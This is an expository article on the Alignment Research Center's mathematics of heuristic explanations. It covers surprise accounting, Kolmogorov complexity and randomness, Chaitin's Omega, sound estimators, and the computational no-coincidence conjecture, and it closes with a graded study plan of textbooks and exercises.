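ARC's example is a circuit whose eight inputs feed two trees of the same shape, each with seven AND and OR gates. NOT gates flip some of the values, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs 1 for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

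With no explanation, each output is 1 with probability one half, so the total surprise is 256 bits. We can reduce this by noticing that the final gate is an OR, which outputs 1 three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND, and the surprise of each output falls to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

Next, we can compare the positions of the NOT gates in the two trees. Each of the eight inputs passes through a NOT gate before entering exactly one of the trees. At the seven later pairs of matching connections, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. Matching values therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, each of the three layers halves this correlation, so the final gate's two inputs have a correlation of −1/8. This raises the probability that the final gate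 outputs 1 from 75% to 78.125%. Specifying the 15 matches takes 15 bits, almost as many as they save.

Finally, wherever the first tree has an AND gate, the second has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, the second tree then computes the opposite of the first, so one of them always outputs 1. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits to the explanation and remove all the remaining surprise.

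| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Check of all 256 inputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the other gates are opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton had built the first tree at random and derived the second from it with De Morgan's laws. This fixed 23 binary choices, which accounts for all 23 bits of surprise. According to ARC, there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced a fact.

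If every input we check gives a 1, the 23-bit explanation has the lowest total once we have checked 54 inputs, even if we don't know in advance that the output is always 1. It then also covers the inputs we haven't checked.

### Why an exhaustive proof removes no surprise

Checking all 256 inputs proves that the circuit always outputs 1, but the total surprise remains 256 bits. Each of the 256 steps could have produced a 0, and the proof doesn't explain why none did. Christiano and colleagues, who made this point in 2022, consider an exhaustive proof a valid explanation but a bad one, because what it leaves unexplained is as surprising as the original fact.

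Their first formula for the quality of an argument π as an explanation of a fact φ was

log₂ G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of the argument. If every bit of the argument is as surprising as a coin toss, this is minus the total surprise. It resembles the way Bayesians score a hypothesis, by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data.

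For a circuit with n inputs, the score with no argument is −2ⁿ, because the probability that 2ⁿ independent outputs are all 1 is 2^(−2ⁿ). (The paper gives this probability as 2⁻ⁿ, apparently by mistake.) An exhaustive proof makes the first term zero, but it has 2ⁿ steps, so its score is no better.

Christiano and colleagues call the exact formula unreasonable because an argument's length is a poor measure of how surprising it is. For example, a full check of ARC's circuit evaluates 15 gates on each of 256 inputs, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. Only the 256 final outputs could have contradicted the claim, but the formula counts every line of the check.

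Under surprise accounting, a lookup table can count as an explanation. If a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, a table of them takes 1,000 bits to specify and leaves no surprise. That total is no lower than with no explanation, but ARC considers the table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Kolmogorov complexity

In an older theory, description length does measure surprise. The description is the shortest program that prints x, and its length in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes K(x) as roughly the compressed size of x.

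K(x) depends on the machine U that runs the programs, but changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant. If a program of v bits makes U imitate another machine, putting it in front of any program for that machine gives a program that runs on U, so U needs at most v extra bits. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it is larger than the whole surprise of ARC's circuit, so Kolmogorov complexity gives no definite answer for such a small example.

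The standard version uses a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. If we feed the machine coin tosses, they begin with a particular program p with probability 2^(−|p|). They cannot begin with two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1:

the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p ≤ 1.

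This is the Kraft inequality. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so a fifth codeword cannot be added.

Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints x when we feed it coin tosses. Shen proves that the complexity K(x) equals, up to a constant, log₂(1/m(x)), which is the surprise of x under this random process.

### Too regular to be chance

If someone claimed to have tossed a fair coin 1,000 times and gotten 0101...01, we would suspect a trick. But the probability of this sequence is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as for any other, so its probability alone cannot justify the suspicion.

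The randomness deficiency of a string x of n bits can justify it. It is

δ(x) = n − K(x).

By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^(n−c) strings have a complexity of n − c or less. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the chance that n coin tosses have a deficiency of c or more is at most 2⁻ᶜ. If a 100-bit program prints the alternating sequence of 1,000 tosses, that sequence has a deficiency of at least 900. The chance that 1,000 coin tosses have a deficiency that large is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰.

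*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the deficiency can therefore serve as a statistical test of whether a string is random. The test remains valid even if we look for patterns after seeing the data, because the bound covers every pattern a program can generate, and an elaborate pattern needs a longer program, which lowers the deficiency.

We can also define the deficiency of a string x relative to any finite set S that contains it, as log₂|S| − K(x | S), where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. *Algorithmic Chaos* explains that if this deficiency is small, x has every simple property that nearly all members of S share. This gives a precise meaning to "typical member" in the definition of sophistication.

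An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test that a program can carry out, in a sense Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966. Given any ε above zero, the program lists finite strings whose total probability is below ε. A sequence fails the test if, for every ε, it begins with one of the listed strings. The definition is restricted to such tests because no sequence passes every test that coin tosses pass with probability 1. For any sequence y, "differs from y" is a test of that kind, and y fails it.

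*Key developments in algorithmic randomness* credits Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr with independently finding the link between Martin-Löf randomness and complexity. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when, for some constant c, its first n bits have a complexity of at least n − c for every n, which means that the deficiency never exceeds c. Complexity must be measured with prefix-free programs here, because no sequence meets the condition with ordinary programs.

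### Chaitin's Omega

Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega (Ω), whose binary digits are random in this sense. Ω is the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when we feed it coin tosses, which equals the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt. We can approach Ω from below by running every program in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever one halts, but we can't tell how close the total is to Ω.

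Suppose someone gave us the first k bits of Ω. We could run the programs until the total reached the number those bits represent. After that, no other program of k bits or fewer could halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ᵏ and push the total above Ω. We would then have the output of every halting program of k bits or fewer, and could pick a string that none of them prints. This string has a complexity above k, but we computed it using only the first k bits of Ω and a fixed procedure. Those bits therefore can't be compressed by more than a constant.

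Christiano and colleagues use Ω as a source of true statements that no argument makes likely. There are 2ᵏ possible statements of the form "the first k bits of Ω are ...", and exactly one is true. They do not expect any heuristic estimator to pick it out better than chance, so the true statement keeps a surprise of about k bits. This limits how probable we can expect every true sentence to look. Singling out one statement from 2ᵏ takes k bits, so the surprise does not mean that anyone has overlooked an explanation.

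A statement can also be unprovable and still have a convincing heuristic argument. For example, let x be the result of a million coin tosses, and let K(x) be its Kolmogorov complexity. The statement "K(x) is greater than 100,000" is almost certainly true, because at most one in 2^900,000 such strings is an exception. But Chaitin proved that every formal theory that proves only true statements has a limit, and the theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 for the usual theories.

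### Adding a time limit

The proof of Chaitin's theorem also shows that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string with complexity above a million bits and print the first one it found. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program can print any number of digits of π, so the first million digits have a very low complexity and a very large deficiency. Yet they look random. The digit 0 appears 99,959 times among the first million decimals, while random digits would average 100,000 zeros with a typical deviation of 300. ARC wants a heuristic explanation to be able to treat the digits of π as random, like the digits of √101.

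One remedy is to count only programs that print x within t steps. This time-bounded complexity is computable in principle, because we can run every program up to a given length for t steps. But the digits of π are quick to compute, so they remain simple unless t is very small. Finzi and colleagues point out that the output of a pseudorandom generator also remains simple, even though it looks random. If a generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits, the time-bounded complexity of the result is at most 128 bits plus a constant.

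The minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models, also adds two costs. It selects the model with the smallest sum of

the length of the model + log₂(1/P(data | model)).

For example, suppose 1,000 coin tosses give 700 heads. If we model the coin as fair, the data have 1,000 bits of surprise. If we model it as having a 70% chance of heads, the surprise of the data falls to 881 bits, but stating the number of heads adds about 10 bits, for a total of about 891. ARC compares surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, a closely related formula that adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

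Finzi and colleagues combine this principle with a time limit. Their models must be able to draw a random sample, and compute the probability of any given string, within T steps. They call the length of the best such model the epiplexity of the data, and the average length of the data when encoded with that model the time-bounded entropy.

With a secure pseudorandom generator, the time-bounded entropy of a million output bits is close to a million, and the epiplexity is close to a constant. A model that assigned the outputs a much higher probability could be used to distinguish them from random bits without the seed, which would break the generator. A heuristic estimator should likewise treat these outputs as random. The digits of π count as simple if there is time to compute them, because they are a fixed string with no secret seed.

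### Explaining a fixed computation

The outputs of ARC's circuit form a string of 256 ones. Given this string, the minimum description length principle would select the model "always outputs 1", which is short and fits perfectly but doesn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way. Randomness deficiency has the same limitation. For a similar circuit with 30 inputs, the deficiency of the outputs would be about a billion bits, which shows that there is a pattern to explain but not why the circuit produces it.

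Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and scores arguments about it, so it can distinguish the De Morgan argument from checking every input, even though both prove the same fact.

However, the scores depend on which circuits we regard as possible alternatives. Counting 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the gate could equally well have been any of the 16 operations on two bits, identifying it would take 4 bits. Surprise accounting has no theorem limiting the effect of this choice, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, for which switching universal machines changes the result by at most a constant.

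It also lacks a definition of the surprise of a single step. If an explanation already covers part of a circuit, checking that part on one input should add no surprise, but there is no general rule for identifying such redundancy. We could try to define a step's surprise as log₂(1/p), where p is the heuristic estimate of its probability given the earlier steps, but this requires a working heuristic estimator.

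The gap matters because ARC planned in 2024 to find explanations by gradient descent, adjusting their parameters to minimise total surprise while the network trained. This requires a formula for surprise that can be computed efficiently. Even epiplexity, which has an exact definition, is hard to use this way. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the usual methods of estimating it do not naturally provide a signal that can be computed efficiently enough for training, and proposes a substitute. The matching sampling principle avoids the problem because it does not score explanations.

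## The conjecture that outrageous coincidences have reasons

Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is the informal claim that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Surprise accounting measures how much of a fact an explanation leaves unexplained, but it doesn't guarantee that a good explanation exists.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, uses this idea to explain why mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Nobody can even prove that the digits don't eventually all become 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, whereas none has appeared in the first 62.8 trillion.

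The second step is less convincing than the first, because some patterns mislead for a long time. For example,

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

Anyone who computed e^(π√163) to only twelve decimal places would guess that it is a whole number. It is the sum of a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and continues with tiny terms, which explains why its decimal part starts with a run of 9s and why the run ends. Gowers points out that this pattern starts immediately and ends late. For π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start only after trillions of digits, and it is hard to imagine what a proof of that would look like.

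Gowers applies the principle only to natural statements, which are roughly those that people can state without arbitrary constants.

### Sound estimators

Christiano and colleagues proposed a version of this conjecture for heuristic estimators. Suppose twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point. After enough failures to find another pair, everyone should stop betting that one will appear, whatever the heuristic argument predicts. This leaves open whether there must be another argument, so far overlooked, that explains why they stopped.

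To make this precise, imagine a sceptic who gives the estimator any set of arguments Π about a statement φ, and a supporter who can then add more. Let U(φ) be the estimate that the supporter can always reach, or at least approach, whatever the sceptic has presented:

U(φ) = inf over Π of (sup over all Π′ containing Π of G(φ | Π′)).

An estimator is sound if U(φ) > 0 for every true φ. A sceptic may push a sound estimator's estimate for a true statement towards zero, but cannot keep it there.

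If a property holds for every whole number from 2 upwards, a sound estimator must be able to find an argument that exceptions become rare fast enough to keep the estimated chance of no exceptions above zero. Suppose the estimator gives the property an independent 1/n chance of failing at each n. The estimated chance that it holds as far as N is then 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × (N − 1)/N, which is 1/N and tends to zero. If the chance of failure is instead 1/n², the estimated chance that the property never fails is one half. Nobody is likely to prove that an interesting estimator is sound, because the proof would have to rule out statements that hold for all numbers by luck alone.

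Some estimators are sound for trivial reasons. An estimator is automatically sound if it never assigns a probability of zero without a disproof. So is one that follows the longest argument it has received, because the supporter can always write a longer one. An estimator that gives a statement a 50% chance after 10¹⁰⁰ confirmed cases is probably sound too, since a true statement of this kind never runs out of confirmed cases. An estimator could also reserve some probability for structure that nobody has found yet. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether that caution is justified, so they consider soundness interesting only for deductive estimators that are reasonable in other ways.

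### How improbable a true sentence can look

A good estimator should give true sentences a probability well above zero. A counting argument suggests a threshold of about 2⁻ᵏ for a sentence of k bits. There are at most 2ᵏ such sentences, so if a well-calibrated estimator gives some of them a final probability below 2⁻ᵏ, we expect fewer than one of those to be true.

The same argument covers all lengths at once. Write |φ| for the length of φ in a prefix-free code. By the Kraft inequality, 2^(−|φ|) adds up to at most 1 over all sentences. Among the sentences with U(φ) below ε·2^(−|φ|), the expected number of true ones is therefore at most ε. This gives the quantitative form of soundness:

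U(φ) > ε·2^(−|φ|) for every true φ.

With ε = 1/1,000, a calibrated estimator has at most a 0.1% chance of ever violating this condition. The bound cannot be much higher, because the probability of the true statement about the first k bits of Omega stays at about 2⁻ᵏ.

For finite claims, such as the claim that a circuit always outputs 1, soundness is trivial because someone can check every input. Christiano and colleagues suggest a stronger condition that limits the length of the argument. For every true φ and every argument π⁻ against it, there should be a reply π⁺ such that

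|π⁺| + log₂(1/G(φ | π⁻, π⁺)) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where δ is a fixed constant. The left side is a crude version of total surprise. For a circuit with 30 inputs and a description of a few thousand bits, checking a billion cases would be far too long. They don't think the |π⁻| term fully deals with misleading arguments, but they expect some condition of this kind to hold.

### Self-reference and set theory

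Kurt Gödel used sentences about provability to show that proof systems are incomplete, and similar sentences limit heuristic estimators. Let L(φ) be the estimate that the supporter can secure by going first, with the sceptic replying. Now take a sentence A that asserts "L(A) < 1". If L(A) = 1, then A is false, yet the supporter can keep its estimate near 1. If L(A) < 1, then A is true, but nobody can make the estimator permanently confident of it. No estimator can therefore reach lasting confidence in exactly the true sentences. (The 2022 paper applies this argument to U as well, but there it fails, because an estimator that believes the longest argument has U(φ) = 1 for every sentence.)

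Christiano and colleagues know of no such obstacle to soundness. The most serious threat is the sentence B, defined as "U(B) = 0", because the estimator would be unsound if B were true. They suggest that B is false and that arguments about it push the estimate up and down forever, so that U(B) = 1. They also suggest that a sentence defined as "U of this sentence is less than 1" is true, and that its U falls short of 1 by the estimator's remaining uncertainty about its own soundness.

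Set theory is a harder case. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZFC, the standard list of axioms for mathematics, is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The default heuristic estimate is that ZFC is inconsistent, because there are infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely does. If ZFC is consistent, a sound estimator needs an argument that overturns this estimate.

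One possible argument is to build sets in stages, starting with the empty set and repeatedly forming the set of all subsets. If the process continues far enough, the resulting sets satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so the axioms cannot contradict one another. One sufficient stopping point is an inaccessible cardinal, a size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or taking their subsets. Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether heuristic arguments favour the existence of such a cardinal.

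Another argument needs an estimator that raises its estimate for a statement when given a proof that a good argument for it exists, even without the argument itself. For any finite selection of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the selection is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof always exists. The estimator might then conclude that every finite selection is almost surely consistent. Any contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC itself would almost surely be consistent. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An estimator might avoid this limit because it would treat the existence of an argument as evidence, not as a guarantee. Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to settle this without an actual estimator.

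### ARC's conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

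According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives C and an advice string π, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- If P(C) is true, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

To see why P(C) is outrageous, treat C as a random rearrangement of the 2³ⁿ possible strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. About 2ⁿ violations of P are therefore expected, and the chance of none is

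(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For larger n, no circuit of reasonable size should satisfy P by chance. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^240,000 such circuits, while the probability that a given circuit satisfies P by chance is e^(−2²⁰), or about 2^(−1,500,000).

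Some circuits do have the property. For example, if C flips every bit, an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) does not account for such structure. ARC conjectures that whenever P(C) holds, it holds because of some structure of this kind, which can be pointed out in a short advice string.

V can make mistakes. Suppose C leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. P then has about one expected violation, so it holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that satisfies P, but may be unable to distinguish these from the ones that don't. It can accept them all, because circuits that leave n bits unchanged are far rarer than one in 100. V can likewise accept any circuit with a very unusual mix of gates.

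### Why reversible circuits

ARC first considered random graphs with three groups of n vertices, where each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. These graphs have about n^1.5 triangles on average, with a typical deviation of about n^0.75. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, an excess that large would be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have it.

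In this setting the principle is true. There is a verifier that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, accepts every graph with that many triangles when given suitable advice, and almost never accepts a random graph. As with the inverse theorems, one known type of structure accounts for every large deviation. If a graph has a normal number of edges but this many triangles, then for some pair of the groups we can assign weights to the vertices so that edges correlate with the weights far more than random edges would. The advice is these weights. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer cycles and to permanents, and ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle.

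ARC's first version of the conjecture for circuits used circuits with n inputs and one output, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. This version failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant function, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a violation can be too rare to find, but random circuits still tend to be constant.

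A reversible circuit cannot be constant. Computer scientists also conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, as the estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) requires. The choice of gates still matters, because a circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates, which flip their third bit only if the other two are both 1, maps all zeros to all zeros. P would then never hold, and V could reject everything. ARC avoids this by choosing each gate from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

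### Almost NP = coNP

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The question "does P(C) hold?" is in coNP, because a single input that violates P certifies a "no" answer.

Deciding whether P holds is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. For any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so P holds for this circuit exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this reversed.) If V never accepted a circuit without the property, it would provide certificates for every problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP does not equal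 coNP.

ARC argues that the conjecture is more than a restatement of an old open problem, because the step from 99% to 100% makes a large difference. Nearly all random objects look random, but a few do not. In a long random string of bits, for instance, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but some strings fall outside this range. V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might lead to P. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists still expect the conjecture to be false.

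*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how far the 99% can rise. It considers only circuits that lack P, and gives those that pass V a second test. Because the original problem is so general, an efficient procedure can turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when V has wrongly accepted C. Running V on f(C) gives a second chance to catch the mistake. A circuit that has P always passes both tests.

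This works only if V rejects at least a fixed share of the transformed circuits, which is an unproven assumption. If each round removes half of the remaining mistakes, 14 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to less than one in a million. However, each round can raise the running time to a higher power, so the procedure never reaches zero error. Hilton replied that the stronger conjecture seemed plausible anyway, but saw no particular reason to believe the assumption.

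Settling the conjecture either way looks hard. If NP equals coNP, a verifier without errors exists and the conjecture is true, so refuting it would also prove that P ≠ NP. A refutation also could not easily identify a specific family of counterexamples, because a proof that every circuit in the family has property P could serve as the advice. Neyman notes that a refutation could still show that counterexamples exist without identifying any.

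ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from ZFC, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has P by pure luck. ARC hopes someone will find a specific V that probably works. Such a V would verify heuristic arguments about one kind of claim.

### Random neural networks

Reversible circuits have little in common with neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace the circuits in the conjecture. Such a network must give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, and they found that whether it does depends on the activation function, the simple function each neuron applies.

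They fix the inputs, draw the weights at random, and scale them so that each neuron's variance stays at 1. Suppose a neuron's values for two inputs have correlation ρ in one layer. In a very wide network, the Hermite expansion gives the correlation in the next layer as

(c₀² + c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2! + ...)/E[φ(Z)²],

where φ is the activation function, Z is standard normal, and c₀ is the average of φ(Z). If ρ is 0, only the first term is left, so unrelated inputs stay unrelated only if c₀ is zero.

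For ReLU, c₀ is about 0.399. Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 with depth. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length, much as ARC's earlier circuits were nearly constant. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 in the next two layers and keeps shrinking towards zero. Tanh needs no adjustment. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the correlations vanish if and only if φ is nonlinear and c₀ is zero, using a standard approximation that ignores small finite-width effects.

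In their version of the conjecture, P(C) means that no input from a certain set makes all n outputs negative. As printed, the set contains 2ⁿ inputs, which is too few. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative, so about 37% of random networks should have P by chance, and no verifier could then reject 99% of random networks. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson uses 2n-bit inputs, which raises the expected number of violations to 2ⁿ, the same as for reversible circuits.

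The match with reversible circuits is still imperfect. In a network of realistic width, the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width, while for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The networks are also untrained.

Aaronson reported at the end of 2025 that he and Dunbar had not managed to answer the question itself. His report predates the AI-written proofs of 2026, so it may be out of date. Aaronson doubts the conjecture, and suspects that when a network has P, the usual reason may be too obscure for any short advice to reveal. ARC has said that a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and to change direction.

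### Arbitrary facts and forgotten ones

Critics of the general principle point to patterns that hold for a very long time and then fail. In a famous example, the number of primes up to x is smaller than the integral of 1/ln t over the same range for every x that anyone has checked, up to at least 10¹⁹, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Both facts have a reason, so the example doesn't contradict the principle. The squares of primes cause the shortfall, as they cause Chebyshev's bias, and rare large fluctuations eventually overcome it.

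Critics also point out that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replies that a reason does not have to be a proof. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a function f whose values are each 0 or 1, with no pattern or bias. They consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that this is false is less than 1 in 10²⁸. Yet a proof would probably need some special structure in f, so the claim may be true and easy to explain but unprovable.

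A harder objection is that some arbitrary facts may have no reason. Suppose someone picks a complicated program at random and it stops after exactly 100 steps. There may be no shorter explanation than running it. Gowers would exclude such facts as unnatural, but Hilton prefers to count the bits needed to specify them. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should happen 1% of the time, about ten of the 1,024 possibilities should happen, and none of them needs a reason. The principle applies only to a coincidence that takes k bits to specify and has a probability far below 2⁻ᵏ. This agrees with the quantitative form of soundness, and explains why ARC chose a property so unlikely that no circuit would be expected to have it by chance.

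The main evidence for the principle is that mathematicians have usually explained the regularities they noticed, but this record could be biased. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people have forgotten the failures, since a regularity that nobody could explain would be famous. The choice of what to study could still bias the record, because, as they observe, mathematicians avoid subjects without useful structure. The Collatz conjecture, for example, concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. No large field has developed around similar processes, partly because so few people have managed to prove anything about them.

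Random circuits avoid this bias because nobody chose them for their structure. ARC experimented with small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with P, and Neyman reports that in each case the reason P held was obvious at a glance. For large circuits, ARC's belief still rests mostly on an intuition it shares with Gowers.

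## The mathematics a reader needs, and who does this work

First-year university probability and linear algebra are enough to follow much of ARC's writing on heuristic estimators. The proofs need more, and how much more depends on the paper.

| Work | To follow the statements | To follow the proofs | For inspiration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2022 | Expected values, linearity, independence, boolean circuits | Covariance and cumulants, with some logic and algorithmic randomness in the appendices | Prime numbers, colliding balls, cryptography |
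| Christiano and colleagues, 2024 | Conditional expectation, covariance, linear regression | Gaussian pairings, counting complexity | Prime numbers, algorithmic fairness, logical induction |
| *A computational no-coincidence principle*, 2025 | Reversible circuits, polynomial time, NP and coNP | Reductions between problems, elementary probability | Gowers's principle, pseudorandom functions |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Cumulants, Hermite polynomials, growth rates | Gaussian pairings, tensor diagrams, harmonic decomposition, Hölder's inequality | Statistical physics, infinitely wide networks |

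Number theory hardly appears outside the last column. A reader should know what the prime number theorem says but does not need to know its proof.

The 2022 paper is the easiest place to start, because it is mostly worked examples and has almost no theorems. Its appendices are harder. Christiano and colleagues advise most readers to skip the part about whether set theory is consistent.

The 2024 paper borrows its idea of accuracy from research on algorithmic fairness, where a predictor is "multiaccurate" if it passes a given set of statistical tests for bias. Its error orthogonality property is modeled on a law of ordinary probability. If someone makes the best possible estimate from some information, the error is uncorrelated with anything else they could work out from that information. Geometrically, the estimate is a perpendicular projection. A reader who knows this will find the paper's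 first half straightforward. Following the main hardness proof takes some practice with reductions, which show that solving one problem would also solve another.

The supplement to the 2026 paper is by far the most demanding text. Wu and colleagues follow the errors in their estimated cumulants through the network, one layer at a time. At each activation function, they write the new errors as a sum of tensor diagrams, which are recipes for multiplying arrays of numbers and adding over shared indices. Every diagram contains at least one of the old errors. A version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates these errors from the true cumulants, and Hölder's inequality bounds their product. If the errors were of order n^(−K/2) before a layer, they still are after it. Squaring this gives the 1/n^K that the paper proves for the mean squared error.

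### An order of study

The six stages below follow the order in which the papers become readable. Each has a standard text and one problem to test whether the reader is ready to move on.

1. **Probability.** *Introduction to Probability*, by Joseph Blitzstein and Jessica Hwang, is free online. Near e^N, about one whole number in N is prime. If N is a billion, how many primes should there be between e^N and e^N + 1,000N, and how much might the count vary? The stretch contains 1,000N numbers, so we expect about 1,000 primes. If we presume independence, the typical deviation is √1,000, or about 32. Christiano and colleagues use this example in 2024 and are quite confident that the count lies between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes have some undiscovered regularity.

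2. **Linear algebra and regression.** Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* covers the first. For the second, the 2024 paper refers readers to *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. Both are free online. Let Y be a standard normal variable, and let f = Y + 1 be an estimator of Y. Is f accurate with respect to Y, and is it accurate with respect to the constant 1? The error, Y − f, is always −1. The average of −1 × Y is 0, so f is accurate with respect to Y. The average of −1 × 1 is −1, so f is not accurate with respect to 1, and subtracting 1 would improve it.

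3. **Circuits and complexity.** The standard text is *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach*, by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak, which has a free draft. Take the formula "(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or z)". The 2024 hardness proof turns it into two partial sums of products of independent standard normal variables. What is the average of one sum times the other? Multiplying two different products gives an average of 0, and squaring one product gives an average of 1, so the answer is the number of terms the sums share. That equals the number of solutions of the formula. Each clause rules out a different one of the eight assignments, which leaves 6.

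4. **Cumulants.** Peter McCullagh's *Tensor Methods in Statistics* covers them in detail, including cumulants of products. A hundred fair coins each score 1 or −1. What is the average fourth power of their total divided by 10? Each coin has a variance of 1 and a fourth cumulant of −2. Cumulants of independent variables add, and dividing by 10 divides the fourth cumulant by 10⁴, so the result has a variance of 1 and a fourth cumulant of −0.02. Its fourth moment is 3 − 0.02 = 2.98, compared with 3 for a normal variable.

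5. **Hermite polynomials.** Ryan O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, also free online, introduces them in its chapter on Gaussian variables. Suppose X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have covariance 0.1. What is the covariance of X³ and Y³? Since z³ = He₃(z) + 3He₁(z), counting pairings gives 9ρ + 6ρ³ for covariance ρ, which is 0.906 here. To check the formula, set ρ = 1. It then gives 15, the average sixth power of a standard normal variable.

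6. **Random weights.** Wu and colleagues cite *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, which has a free version. Let W be an n × n matrix of independent normal weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Let M be a diagonal matrix with 1 in half of its diagonal entries and −1 in the other half. What is the average sum of the squared entries of WMWᵀ? Pairing the four copies of W gives

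(2/n)² × [n × (trace of M)² + (n + n²) × (sum of squared entries of M)].

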